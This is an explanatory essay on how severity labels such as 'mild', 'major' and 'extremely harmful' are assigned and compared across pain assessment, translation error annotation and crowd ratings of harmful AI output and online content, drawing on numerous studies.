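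### Sex and catastrophizing

Boonstra and colleagues also found that the cut-offs did not depend on the patient's sex. One analysis in an earlier study of neck pain had put the end of "mild" at 4 for women and 6 for men, but the researchers concluded that the differences between the sexes were small.

Catastrophizing, a tendency to dwell on pain and expect the worst, did seem to matter. Among the half of the patients who catastrophized more, the cut-offs matched those for the whole sample. In the other half, "mild" ended at 3 and "moderate" at 6. Taken at face value, this means a rating of 4 would count as moderate pain for a patient who catastrophizes less, but mild pain for one who catastrophizes more.

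There are good reasons to doubt this. In the calmer half, the winning division barely beat the whole-sample division, with an F of 173.1 against 172.3. It came first in only 29% of the random resamples, against 23% for the whole-sample division. The difference is also in the wrong direction, since calm patients reported less disability than catastrophizers at every pain score, including 4. Boonstra and colleagues say the shift may be due to chance, or picking the highest F may not be the best way to find cut-offs. The contradiction is less strange if "moderate" means only "the middle group of these patients", because the middle group of a calmer sample can be less disabled.

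Differences between illnesses need the same caution. In *Cutpoints for mild, moderate and severe pain in patients with osteoarthritis*, Kapstad, Hanestad and colleagues (2008) found that "moderate" ended at 6 for hip arthritis and at 7 for knee arthritis. But one of their three statistics gave the hip patients the same cut-offs as the knee patients.

### A patient who reports 4

Conversion tables turn such findings into rules, but they disagree about where mild pain ends. *Management of Acute Pain in Adults in the Emergency Department* (2024), a guideline from RCEM, the professional body for emergency doctors in the UK, puts mild pain at 1–3. A common table given in *Cancer Pain Assessment and Classification* (Caraceni and Shkodra, 2019) puts it at 1–4. Researchers still use both boundaries. Mild pain ends at 4 in *Post-mastectomy pain syndrome and sleep disorders* (2025) and at 3 in *Longitudinal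 Changes in Somatosensory Function and Their Association with Pain Trajectory Groups* (2026).

Other sources disagree about where "moderate" ends and "severe" begins. *Factors associated with adherence to guidelines in cancer pain management*, a study from an Ethiopian hospital, extends "moderate" to 7. *Numerical Cut Points for Mild, Moderate and Severe Pain* checks an earlier table for burns that starts "severe" at 6.

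| Patients | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns, US | 0–2 | 3–5 | 6–10 |
| Emergency departments, UK | 1–3 | 4–6 | 7–10 |
| Cancer, Ethiopia | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–10 |
| Cancer, Caraceni and Shkodra's table | 1–4 | 5–6 | 7–10 |
| Chronic muscle, bone and joint pain, Netherlands | 1–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 |

Every number from 3 to 7 gets two different words somewhere in this table.

Suppose Clara arrives at an emergency department with a sprained wrist and rates her pain a 4. Under RCEM's table her pain is moderate, so she should get adequate pain relief within 15 minutes of arriving, and staff should check within 30 minutes of the dose whether it worked. If the department instead used the table that ends "mild" at 4, the 15-minute target would not cover her, and the check could wait an hour.

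The word can also affect which drug she gets. IAEM's *Emergency Department Analgesia in Adults* (2013), an Irish guideline, recommends paracetamol or ibuprofen for mild pain. For moderate pain, doctors can combine paracetamol with one anti-inflammatory drug, such as ibuprofen or diclofenac, and possibly add an oral opioid such as co-codamol, which contains codeine. So whether a doctor considers an opioid for Clara may depend on which table the doctor uses.

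*Optimizing Opioid Use in Pain Management* questions giving cancer patients weak opioids, the ladder's middle step, because more than half of them need a strong opioid within two weeks anyway. It suggests that low doses of strong opioids may work faster and more reliably. If doctors skip the middle step, the line between "mild" and "moderate" pain could come to determine whether a patient gets paracetamol or morphine.

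A single study can contain both boundaries. *A Chinese medicine warm compress (Wen Jing Zhi Tong Fang)* classifies pain as mild up to 44 mm on the 100 mm line but only up to 3 on the numeric scale. A patient who marked 40 mm and said "4" would have had mild pain on the line and moderate pain on the numeric scale.

Many doctors consider more than the number when deciding whether to treat pain. The doctors interviewed for *Palliative medicine physicians' experiences using the Numeric Rating Scale for pain assessment* had dropped an old rule that anyone reporting 3 or more should get pain relief. They now commonly ask whether the patient wants relief and whether the pain is acceptable.

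In *Moving beyond pain scores* (2017), van Boekel, Vissers and colleagues analyzed the records of 9,082 patients after major surgery. They estimated that 47% of patients who rated their pain a 7 when moving on the first day after surgery found it acceptable. At scores of 0 to 4, patients called the pain unacceptable in about 9% of assessments. The best cut-off was 5 when compared with the patient's own opinion, but 4 when compared with a nurse's judgment of whether the patient could move well enough to recover. The researchers didn't recommend relying on either cut-off because neither separated the patients well enough.

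### What patients mean by the words

In *Exploration of Hospital Inpatients' Use of the Verbal Rating Scale of Pain*, Bosdet, Herron and Williams (2021) asked 45 inpatients in London how they chose between "mild", "moderate", "severe" and "very severe".

Most of the patients (34) judged their pain by what it stopped them from doing. One patient could follow a conversation in mild pain, missed parts of it in moderate pain and couldn't have one in severe pain. But 25 patients also considered the sensation itself, including how long it lasted and how many places hurt. Seventeen compared it with other pains, such as kidney stones or an imagined gunshot wound, and 15 considered whether they could bear it. So when two patients both say "severe", one may mean that they can't hold a conversation and the other that the pain is nearly as bad as kidney stones.

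Many also used the word to influence what the nurse would do. Twenty patients described understating their pain, some because they didn't want to seem "soft" and others to avoid a discussion about painkillers. Four described overstating it, one because moderate pain would have become severe by the time the drugs arrived. Reviewers of AI output could also be tempted to overstate errors if they know that only those labeled "severe" reach the safety team.

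Bosdet and colleagues also asked patients to place the words on a line from 0 to 100. Among the 21 who placed all of them, the average positions were 12 for "mild", 33 for "moderate", 64 for "severe" and 85 for "very severe". Hospitals often score such words 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. An improvement from "severe" to "moderate" then counts as one point, the same as an improvement from "mild" to "no pain", although the first is more than two and a half times as large on the line.

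These patients had seen the words in order, so the exercise is weak evidence of whether a stronger word reliably means more pain. Lund, Lundeberg and colleagues (2005) ran a better test in *Lack of interchangeability between visual analogue and verbal rating pain scales*. They had 80 patients in Stockholm rate their current pain both with a word and on a 100-point line, then compared the patients in pairs. The patient with the stronger word marked a lower point on the line in only about 6% of pairs.

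The boundaries between the words were far less consistent. Among patients with chronic pain of no clear cause, "moderate" covered marks from 26 to 66 and "severe" covered marks from 41 to 92, so a mark of 50 could go with either word. The boundary between "moderate" and "severe" was about 66 in this group but about 51 among patients whose pain came from damaged tissue. Each group had only about 30 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

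Individual patients were consistent in their choice of words. When Lund and colleagues repeated the ratings, 94% of patients chose the same word again, while only 20% marked the same point on the line. Repeating a word is much easier, though, because there were only five words and the line had 101 points.

### Words and numbers in Nepal

Some people find numbers harder to use than words. *The utility and validity of pain intensity rating scales* (Pathak, Sharma and Jensen, 2018) tested four scales on 202 adults in Nepal with muscle, bone or joint pain. About 60% had at most five years of schooling. The participants rated their worst and average pain on each scale, then said which scale they preferred.

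| Scale | Made an error | Preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 0 to 10 | 64% | 12% |
| A 100 mm line | 33% | 15% |
| Six words or phrases | 24% | 19% |
| Six drawings of faces | 18% | 38% |

The remaining 16% had no preference. Faces were clearly the favorite, but the difference between words and numbers was small enough to be due to chance.

Pathak and colleagues recorded an error if, for example, a patient couldn't answer after three explanations or rated their worst pain below their average pain. The most common error with numbers, which 36% of patients made, was to give a range such as "3–5". That is an error only because the form requires a single number. A patient who says "3–5" may be describing the pain accurately, and the range includes both "mild" and "moderate" scores in RCEM's table.

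About a quarter of patients couldn't give a number, while only 6% couldn't choose a word. Most Nepalis can count to ten but, as Pathak and colleagues explain, rarely use numbers for something as abstract as the strength of a feeling. Older people made more errors on every scale. Pathak and colleagues report in their results that people with less schooling did too, but write in their discussion that schooling had no effect.

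The most common error with the word list was describing pain in terms that weren't on it, which about 15% of patients did. The researchers had translated the list directly from an existing scale without checking which words Nepalis normally use for pain.

*Developing the Chinese version of the new 5-level EQ-5D descriptive system* describes how a health questionnaire's designers looked for Chinese phrases that matched the English and Spanish ones. They asked people to rate how severe various Chinese phrases sounded on a scale out of 100. The phrase for "slight" had to score 15–20, "moderate" 40–45 and "severe" 75–80. The same check might have caught the Chinese mistranslation of "unlikely" in the climate panel's report.

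### Only the patient feels the pain

Clinicians interviewed for *A Novel Method for Digital Pain Assessment Using Abstract Animations* said that you can compare one person's 5 with the same person's 9, but "you cannot compare two individuals' 9's". If Clara reports a 4 and a man with the same sprain reports a 7, he may feel more pain or he may use higher numbers for the same pain. Ana's and Ben's labels had the same ambiguity, but here nobody else can examine the pain to resolve it.

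Checking pain against disability doesn't solve this problem, because in Boonstra's study the same patients rated both. Someone who gives high numbers for pain may give high numbers for everything. A nurse's observations are more independent, but they can mislead too. One of the London inpatients did crosswords and listened to music while in pain, and complained that staff took this as a sign that nothing hurt.

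AI output is easier to study than pain because fifty reviewers can read the same paracetamol answer. A researcher can then tell them what five grams does to the liver and see who still calls the answer "slightly off". But a reviewer like Ana can be wrong about how severe a harm is, because she is judging harm to somebody else. A patient like Clara may exaggerate her pain or play it down, but she can hardly be mistaken about how much her wrist hurts.

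## Translation errors: the weight of "minor" and "major"

Translation researchers have built the most explicit system for turning severity words into numbers. The system, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), came out of two EU research projects between 2012 and 2018. An annotator marks each error in a translation, gives it a category such as grammar or mistranslation, and labels its severity, usually "minor" or "major". A formula then turns the labels into a score.

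Many later studies follow the version that Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) set out in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They hired six professional translators for each language pair to annotate human and machine translations of news from English into German and from Chinese into English. Major errors were those "that may confuse or mislead the reader due to significant change in meaning", or that appeared in a prominent place. Minor errors would not mislead readers, but readers would notice them or find the text less clear or appealing. Annotators could also mark matters of taste as "neutral", which carried no penalty.

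These definitions mostly tie "major" to a consequence, misleading the reader, much as drug regulators tie "serious" to a hospital stay. But the same paper also describes major errors as "actual translation or grammatical errors" and minor ones as smaller imperfections. A wrong German article is a grammatical error that misleads no one, so it is minor by the first description but major by the second. The annotators seem to have judged errors by their consequences, since they called only 4.7% of the grammar errors in German major.

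Many MQM schemes have a third level, "critical", for errors that do disproportionate harm in a particular use. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because they expected annotators of general texts to disagree about which errors qualify.

### From labels to a score

In this version, each major error in a segment (a passage of one or more sentences) adds 5 points to the segment's penalty, and each minor error adds 1. Minor punctuation errors add only 0.1, and a segment too garbled to annotate gets 25. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, so 25 is also the highest possible penalty. The researchers average the penalties over annotators and then over segments to score each translation system.

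The weight of 5 for a major error is a convention, and the MQM standard recommends different weights: 1 for a minor error, 10 for a major one and 100 for a critical one. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and checked how often the ranking of the systems stayed the same when they resampled the test segments. With a weight of 5, it stayed the same in 39% of the samples for German and 28% for English, compared with 33% and 21% with a weight of 10. They chose 5 as the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling systems apart. That is a sensible way to choose a weight for ranking systems, but it doesn't show that one misleading sentence is as bad as five awkward ones.

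Suppose a medicine leaflet tells patients to take a tablet twice a day. Translation A gets this right but contains six awkward phrases, each a minor error. Translation B says "twice a week", which is a major error, but has no other errors.

| Cost of a major error | Penalty for A (six minor) | Penalty for B (one major) | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 5 | B |
| 10 | 6 | 10 | A |

Even if two annotators agreed on every label here, which translation wins would still depend on the severity weight, which neither of them chose. A is clearly the better translation for a leaflet, but B may well be better if the tablets belong to a character in a novel, so no single weight suits both texts.

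Later studies have combined the weights in odd ways. In *Human Evaluation of English-Irish Transformer-Based NMT* (2024), Lankford, Afli and Way took the weight of 10 for a major error from the standard but kept 25 for a garbled sentence. Three major errors in one sentence would therefore be penalized more than a garbled sentence, though their annotators found no garbled sentences, so this didn't affect the results. In *MQM-APE* (2024), Lu, Ding and colleagues had language models find the errors, and gave major errors a weight of 5 and critical errors 25. A critical error counts as much as five major errors in their scheme and ten in the standard. They also had the model correct each error and discarded any whose correction didn't improve the translation, which tests whether an error matters but not how much.

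Developers make the same kind of choice when they turn preference labels such as "slightly better" into training numbers, or when they use a model judge to weigh errors in image descriptions.

### How often annotators agree

*GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2024) measured agreement in six translation directions. For each, two experts annotated a practice batch, discussed their disagreements and revised their work before annotating the rest separately. The table gives kappa for whole segments and Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure on the same scale, for the marked words.

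| General texts | Segments (kappa) | Marked words (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| English to Russian | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Russian to English | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| Chinese to English | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Chinese to Hindi | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Hindi to Chinese | 0.23 | 0.50 |

Agreement also varied somewhat by subject. For Chinese to English, kappa was 0.31 on technology texts and 0.37 on biomedical ones. Yan and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.21 for the English-German annotations by Freitag's team.

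These figures are low for trained professionals, but they don't show what the professionals disagreed about. They may have disagreed about whether there was an error, which words it covered, or how severe it was. Yan and colleagues don't report agreement on severity separately. Lankford and colleagues don't either, but they give kappa for each category of error. Most of their values are a perfect 1, but they come from 20 sentences and include categories in which neither annotator found an error.

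Freitag's team found that the strictest annotator gave 45% more penalty points than the most lenient one for German, and 79% more for English. The annotators had similar workloads and the same mix of systems, though not the same documents. A strict annotator may find more errors or call more of them major, and the penalty totals don't separate the two.

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, do separate the two kinds of disagreement, though only for English to German. They compared MQM annotations by their own professionals with earlier ones of the same translations from WMT, an annual conference where translation systems compete. The marked words overlapped for 50.2% of errors. They overlapped and had the same severity for 23.7%. (The caption attributes these figures to a different method, but the text describes MQM annotators, and the figures cover error categories,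 which only MQM uses.)

When both teams marked an error in the same place, they gave it the same severity only 47% of the time. Each team called about two-thirds of its errors minor and one-third major, and random labels in those proportions would match 56% of the time. The errors that both teams marked may have had a different mix of severities, and some pairs may have been different errors, because an overlap of one character counted as the same place. Even so, there is no sign here that the teams agreed on severity more often than they would by chance.

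When the same annotators repeated the work two months later, 29.3% of errors overlapped, and 16.9% both overlapped and had the same severity. Severity therefore matched for 58% of the overlapping errors, which is also close to chance.

Annotators disagreed even more about whether there was an error at all. The WMT annotators marked 3.37 errors per segment and Kocmi's marked 0.53, yet both groups rated 33% of the errors they marked as major. If the extra errors were mostly small ones that a quicker reader would miss, the WMT team should have had a lower share of major errors. Perhaps the quicker team missed large and small errors alike. Or perhaps annotators use "major" for the worst third of whatever they have marked, much as "moderate" pain can come to mean the middle group of a particular set of patients.

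The share of errors labeled major varies by language pair. Freitag's annotators called 12.1% of errors major in English-to-German translations and 46.7% in Chinese-to-English ones. For mistranslations alone, the figures were 27.2% and 71.5%, and for awkward style they were 4.6% and 17.1%. Chinese is harder to translate into English than English is into German, so the errors may have been worse. But different people annotated the two language pairs, and the Chinese-to-English group may have had a lower threshold for "major". As with Ana and Ben, we can't tell which explanation is right from the labels alone.

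### Adding an overall score

Kocmi and colleagues propose Error Span Annotation (ESA), which relies less on the labels. Annotators mark errors as minor or major but don't categorize them by type, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. The ranking uses that score instead of a formula, so nobody has to choose weights for minor and major errors.

It also avoids two flaws in the formula. A text twice as long, with twice as many errors, gets twice the penalty even though its quality is the same. And one mistake can count twice if it affects two words, as when a German system picks the wrong verb for "enter" and that verb takes a different auxiliary.

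ESA's definitions are shorter than Freitag's and probably vaguer. An error is major if it "seriously changed meaning", makes the text hard to read or "decreases usability", and almost any error decreases usability a little.

ESA ranked 74 of 78 pairs of systems in the same order as the reference, WMT's MQM annotations. Kocmi's own MQM annotators also agreed with the reference on 74 pairs. ESA annotators needed no MQM training and took about a third less time.

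The overall score also contained information missing from the labels. On individual segments, its rank correlation with the reference was 0.227 in one round of annotation and 0.250 in another. Scores calculated by applying the 5-to-1 formula to the same annotators' labels had lower correlations of 0.170 and 0.236, though the second difference is small.

The evidence on consistency is mixed. Two groups of ESA annotators agreed more closely than two MQM teams did (0.254 against 0.116), but the MQM teams used different software and saw the translations in a different order. When annotators repeated their own work, the rank correlation was lower for ESA (0.149) than for MQM (0.207), although Kocmi and colleagues write that ESA was higher on every measure. A second statistic, for how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, was higher for ESA (0.403 against 0.189).

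### Adding more levels

Another response is to give annotators more severity labels. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, argue that some errors are clearly worse than minor but not major. Their protocol, RATE, grades errors from 1 to 5. Thirteen professional translators used it on eight Russian translations of the same English texts, seven by machines and one by a human. They gave the middle grade, 3, to about 27% of the errors they marked.

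However, the instructions describe the levels mainly in bands. Errors at 4 and 5 distort the meaning, and errors at 2 and 3 hurt style or readability, but translators get little guidance on whether a distortion is a 4 or a 5. Level 1, for "negligible or arguable errors", mixes severity with confidence, because a negligible error is mild while an arguable one may not be an error at all.

RATE's most impressive result was finding statistically significant differences between all eight translations. Popov and colleagues compared RATE with WMT's ESA annotations and with new ESA annotations by their in-house staff.

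| Annotation | Median time per segment | Errors per segment | Groups it could tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 4 |
| In-house ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 5 |
| RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 8 |

The five levels can't explain this result, because the researchers had converted them back to two before making the comparison, counting 4s and 5s as major and 2s and 3s as minor, and ignoring the 1s. When they added up the original levels instead, the top three translations were no longer significantly different. A likelier explanation is that skilled people spent eleven times as long on each segment, and Popov and colleagues suggest that the choice of annotators may matter more than the protocol. They don't report how often two translators gave an error the same level. Their only agreement figure is that in-house ESA annotators marked overlapping words for 59% of errors.

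Kim, Park and Kim (2026) describe an automatic evaluator in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*. FACET prompts a language model to find errors in three separate passes, for accuracy, fluency and consistency, and to grade each error from 1 to 4. The scale follows WMT's guidelines for human annotators, with 1 and 2 counting as minor and 3 and 4 as major.

Every level on this scale has its own description, and level 3 is fairly easy to tell from the levels below it, because it is where the reader starts to be misled. The line between 3 and 4 is much less clear. An error at 3 "noticeably distorts" the meaning and an error at 4 is a "substantial distortion", so the model has to decide how much more "substantial" is than "noticeable". The scale also fits some errors badly. In the fluency pass, the model has to grade spelling and grammar on a scale about changes in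 meaning, even though its instructions are not to judge meaning.

The extra levels did help Kim and colleagues remove false alarms. In the consistency pass, the model often marked normal grammatical endings as errors, mostly at level 1, so they discarded that pass's 1s. As in RATE, the lowest level seems to have included doubtful errors as well as slight ones. It is unknown whether four levels give better translation scores than two, because WMT hadn't yet released its human ratings and Kim and colleagues didn't test a two-level version.

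### How many minor errors equal a major one?

On average, professional annotators with written definitions use "major" for worse errors than "minor". In Kocmi's study, the number of major errors in a segment correlated at −0.52 with its overall score, compared with −0.20 for minor errors. In Freitag's study, professional translators ranked every human translation above every machine translation, which the raters at WMT, some of them crowd workers, had not done. The translators didn't have to agree on each error to produce this ranking, because many individual disagreements cancel out in an average over hundreds of segments.

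ESA also provides the most direct evidence about spacing, because each annotator gave both labels and an overall score. Kocmi and colleagues found that the labels predicted the scores best with a weight of 4.8, close to the 5 that Freitag's team had chosen for other reasons.

But the annotators had to complete a tutorial correctly before they could start. There they learned to give 80% to a short sentence with one minor error, and 20% and 5% to sentences with one major error each. The minor error therefore lowered the score by 20 points and the major ones by 80 and 95, so a major error counted 4 to 4.75 times as much as a minor one. The annotators may partly have reproduced this ratio they had just learned. A single best-fitting weight can also hide differences between annotators, some of whom might put it at 2 and others at 10.

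RATE shows that the choice can change which translation scores better. Popov and colleagues scored the same annotations in two ways. With major errors at 5 and minor ones at 1, a translation by the language model Claude 3.5 beat the human one, 9.27 penalty points to 9.38, a statistically significant difference. When they added up the five levels instead, the human translation scored slightly better, 12.15 to 12.56, but the difference was not significant.

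A level 3 error counts a fifth as much as a level 5 error under the first method and three-fifths as much under the second. The human translation was more fluent but less accurate than Claude's, and errors of meaning had a higher average severity (3.89) than errors of form (2.74). Giving severe errors more relative weight, as the first method does, therefore helped Claude's translation.

Freitag and colleagues treat the marked errors, rather than any one score, as the main product of an annotation, because other people can derive their own scores from them. A publisher of medicine leaflets could deduct 100 points for a wrong dose, and a publisher of novels could deduct 2. Both would need to see the marked words, because they couldn't tell from the label "major" that the error was about a dose.

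## Harm ratings: how groups and countries use the same severity scale

The translators who disagreed about "major" were professionals with written definitions. Companies often ask members of the public to rate how harmful AI output is, and give them little more than a scale from "not harmful" to "completely harmful". Pooling these ratings makes sense only if the raters all interpret the scale in much the same way.

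Mishra and colleagues at Google looked for differences between groups in two public datasets. The first contains AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. Members of the public scored the images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Five trained raters per image also followed written guidelines and answered only "safe" or "unsafe". The public raters formed 30 groups of nearly equal size, one for each combination of five ethnicities, three generations and two genders.

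Thirty-five raters scored one image generated from the prompt "stubbed toe nothing gory". Fourteen gave it a 2 and ten gave it a 3, but the scores ranged from 0 to 4. Five of the six 4s came from women and four of the five lowest scores came from men, though 35 people are too few to show a difference between the sexes. The paper itself describes a 2 for this image inconsistently, as "unsafe", "slightly unsafe" and "moderately harmful".

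### Ordering harms and separating them

Mishra and colleagues call a rater responsive if the rater's scores follow the severity of what they rate. They measure this in two ways. To illustrate both with an invented example, suppose Ana and Ben score the same 100 images, 50 of which the trained raters consider violations.

| Score | Ana: images | Ana: violations among them | Ben: images | Ben: violations among them |
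|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2 (10%) | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| 1 | 20 | 6 (30%) | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| 2 | 20 | 10 (50%) | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| 3 | 20 | 14 (70%) | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| 4 | 20 | 18 (90%) | 15 | 12 (80%) |

The ordering measure (monotonic precision area) tests whether a higher score means a higher chance of a violation. For every pair of scores, it takes the rise in the share of violations from the lower score to the higher one, with a penalty for any fall. It adds these up and divides the total by the largest possible, which is 6 on this scale. Ana gets 4/6, or 0.67. Ben gets 3/6, or 0.50, because a 4 from him is no more likely than a 1 to mark a violation.

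The separating measure (weighted recall area) is the chance that a randomly chosen violation has a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable image, with ties counting as failures. Ben does better on this measure, with 0.82 against Ana's 0.75, so he spots violations well even though he grades their severity badly.

The trained raters didn't rate how bad a violation was, so the ordering measure tests whether higher scores indicate a more likely violation, not a worse one. Mishra and colleagues connect the two by assuming that trained raters differ in strictness, so a worse image gets more "unsafe" verdicts. This helps with borderline images, but when all five trained raters call an image unsafe, their verdicts can't show how bad it is.

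### The reference decides which group looks worst

When ratings were compared with the guidelines, the Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest ordering scores, though they separated violations from acceptable images about as well as other groups did. Among East Asian raters as a whole, the share of violations didn't consistently rise as scores went from 1 to 3.

Mishra and colleagues then used the scores of all the other public raters as the benchmark instead of the guidelines. This time the Black groups came last on both measures. The researchers suggest that the crowd may miss harms that historically marginalized people notice, and that the guidelines may cover those harms better. They didn't test this explanation.

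Breaking the ordering scores down by the kind of violation, again with the guidelines as the reference, makes the picture less tidy.

| Raters | Sexual images | Violent images | Biased images |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| South Asian | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Latinx raters agreed with the guidelines less than any other group on sexual images, but they ranked second on violent images and tied for first on biased ones. So their disagreement is mainly about sexual images, rather than harm in general.

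The differences between columns are also much larger than those between rows. In every group, a high score is a better indicator that an image breaks the rules when the image is sexual than when it is biased. The ordering measure depends partly on how common violations are in each category, but the separating measure doesn't, and it shows a similar gap (0.62 to 0.66 for sexual images, roughly 0.5 for the others). Pooling a 3 for bias with a 3 for nudity therefore combines scores that differ in how well they indicate a violation.

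The second dataset contains 107,620 online comments, which people scored from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic". It has no trained raters, so the crowd was the only reference. LGBTQ+ groups and groups for whom religion was important had lower ordering scores. People aged 18 to 24 did best on the two measures combined, which may be because they know the slang, since the comments came from websites where young people are the most active users.

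A low score doesn't show that a group is careless or incompetent. In the image data, the Black groups fell to last place when the researchers changed the standard, even though the groups' ratings stayed the same. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups, but they recommend choosing the most responsive raters within each group. This has a similar risk on a smaller scale, because each group's panel members would be those who agree most with the reference.

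These results reflect how raters order items by severity much more than how high they score them. When Mishra and colleagues lowered some of the raters' higher scores in a simulation, the ordering measure hardly changed. A group could therefore score well on ordering even if it is stricter or more lenient than the rest.

### Same order, different levels

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) describes almost the reverse case. Four raters, whose experience of disability covered mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision, scored 175 prompts about disability from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. One prompt asked for reasons why people with visual impairments shouldn't vote. When scores were averaged within each of 12 categories of harm, the raters ranked the categories in nearly the same order. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.99, equivalent to a swap or two between neighboring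 categories. But the raters' median scores ranged from 2 to 4.

This clearly illustrates how raters can agree on the order without sharing thresholds, but it rests on four people. The paper's authors also served as annotators, and they had built the categories, so they had plenty of opportunity to converge on a ranking. They also found that each rater gave the highest scores to the categories closest to their own disability, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.99.

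People also agreed more easily on which kinds of harm are grave than on whether a particular response was harmful. "Erasure", which means ignoring a disability where it matters, had the highest average score, 4.55 out of 5. But when pairs of raters judged chatbot responses for harm, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.18 for erasure, compared with an average of 0.31.

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an irony dataset with the opposite pattern, in which two groups have similar average ratings but rank the texts differently. Men called 32% of the texts ironic and women 30%, but the majority of men and the majority of women gave different verdicts on 26% of the texts. Some of those reversals are probably due to chance, and irony isn't harm, but the example shows why comparing two groups' averages can miss most of their disagreement.

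### Across countries

In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful post, with each person judging a random half. The researchers worried that a scale with a fixed top would hide how much worse the worst harms are, so they asked how large a fine the poster should pay and how much Facebook should spend to remove the post immediately. People also rated how upsetting each post would be, in five steps from "not at all" to "extremely".

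The countries ranked the harms in clearly different orders. Rank correlations between pairs of countries ran from 0.63 (Egypt and Vietnam) to 0.89 (India and the Philippines). For both the sexualization of minors and the depiction of self-injury, the highest and lowest country rankings were 45 places apart out of 66, but clickbait came last or second to last everywhere. As with the climate panel's probability words, translation may account for some of the differences.

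The answers given in money can't show whether one country is stricter than another. To make currencies and incomes comparable, Jiang and colleagues rescaled each person's answers so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 550,000. If everyone in Turkey had demanded fines ten times as large, the rescaled results would be the same.

The survey is more informative about the spacing between severity levels. When Americans rated severity in money, they treated child exploitation as almost 15 times as severe as clickbait. On the five-word scale, its average rating was only 1.88 times as high (4.68 against 2.48), and that ratio depends on numbering "not at all" as 1. Starting from 0 would make it about 2.5. The two questions don't measure quite the same thing, since one is about fines and the other is about feelings. But someone who has called one post "extremely upsetting" can't give a worse post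 a stronger rating.

In every country, severity rose faster toward the top of the ranking, roughly along an exponential curve, but the steepness varied a lot. In the fitted curves, the worst harm is about 7.5 times as severe as the mildest in Vietnam and 2.7 times in India. Indians may see smaller differences between harms, or they may disagree more about how to rank them, which would pull the averages closer together.

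In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate English social media comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment, so the regions' ratings can be compared. Raters from China, Brazil and Egypt used the labels in significantly different proportions from raters in the other countries.

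Davani and colleagues don't test separately whether regions also order comments differently, but three comments that split the regions evenly suggest they may. In Oceania, the majority found a complaint about transgender athletes offensive but not a comment that grouped same-sex marriage with adultery and theft. In the region made up of India and Singapore, the majority found only the second comment offensive. If the two regions had the same order and differed only in threshold, the region with the lower threshold would object to everything the other objected to. So they must have ordered these two comments differently. This evidence is weak, because few people per region rated each comment and the researchers picked these three from 4,554 for their extreme disagreement.

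Half the participants read a definition of "extremely offensive" and the other half relied on their own. Davani and colleagues don't report whether ratings differed less between regions among those who read the definition.

### How little group membership predicts

The evidence suggests that a company would achieve little by learning how each group uses the scale and correcting for these differences.

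In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. Their example of a 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and their example of a 100 was a question about trafficking children. People who had encountered more toxicity online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Together, raters' traits, including psychological ones, explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Traits could not have explained most of the variation, since much of it is between harmless prompts and terrible ones, but 2.3% and 6.9% are still small.

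Raters also agreed with members of their own group little more than with outsiders. In Google's image data, agreement, measured on the same scale as kappa, was 0.23 to 0.27 within ethnic groups and 0.23 to 0.25 with outsiders. In D3CODE, it was 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and 0.09 to 0.11 across them. Two raters from Latin America will therefore disagree about "extremely offensive" nearly as much as a Latin American and a European would.

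People agree more at the ends of the scale. Li and colleagues found the most disagreement about prompts of middling to high harm, and the eight countries in Jiang's study agreed most about the mildest and the worst posts. This is partly arithmetic, because an average close to 100 is possible only if nearly everyone gives a very high rating, and a harm can rank close to last overall only if most countries put it there. But the middle of the scale is also harder to use, since raters had examples only at 0 and 100 and had to work out for themselves what a 60 should be.

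### How disagreement disappears

Most datasets show none of this, because someone resolves the annotators' disagreements before the data is used to train or test a model. For *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025) opened TikTok, YouTube and Instagram accounts as 13-year-olds and 18-year-olds and labeled 3,000 of the videos that the platforms showed them. They rated the severity of harmful videos as low, medium or high. If one annotator chose "low" and another "high", the rule was to record "medium".

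In one clip, a performer used inflammatory language in a comic sketch. One annotator saw it as parody, and another found it indistinguishable from serious hate speech. Neither thought the clip was moderately harmful, but its final label was "medium". That label covers both videos that everyone found moderately bad and videos that some annotators saw as a joke and others as vile, and the two kinds can't be separated using only the final labels. A platform that restricted only "high" videos would leave all these disputed videos up.

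The procedure also hides disagreement because a second annotator checked a video only if the first had called it harmful. If the first annotator missed a harm, no second annotator had the chance to disagree.

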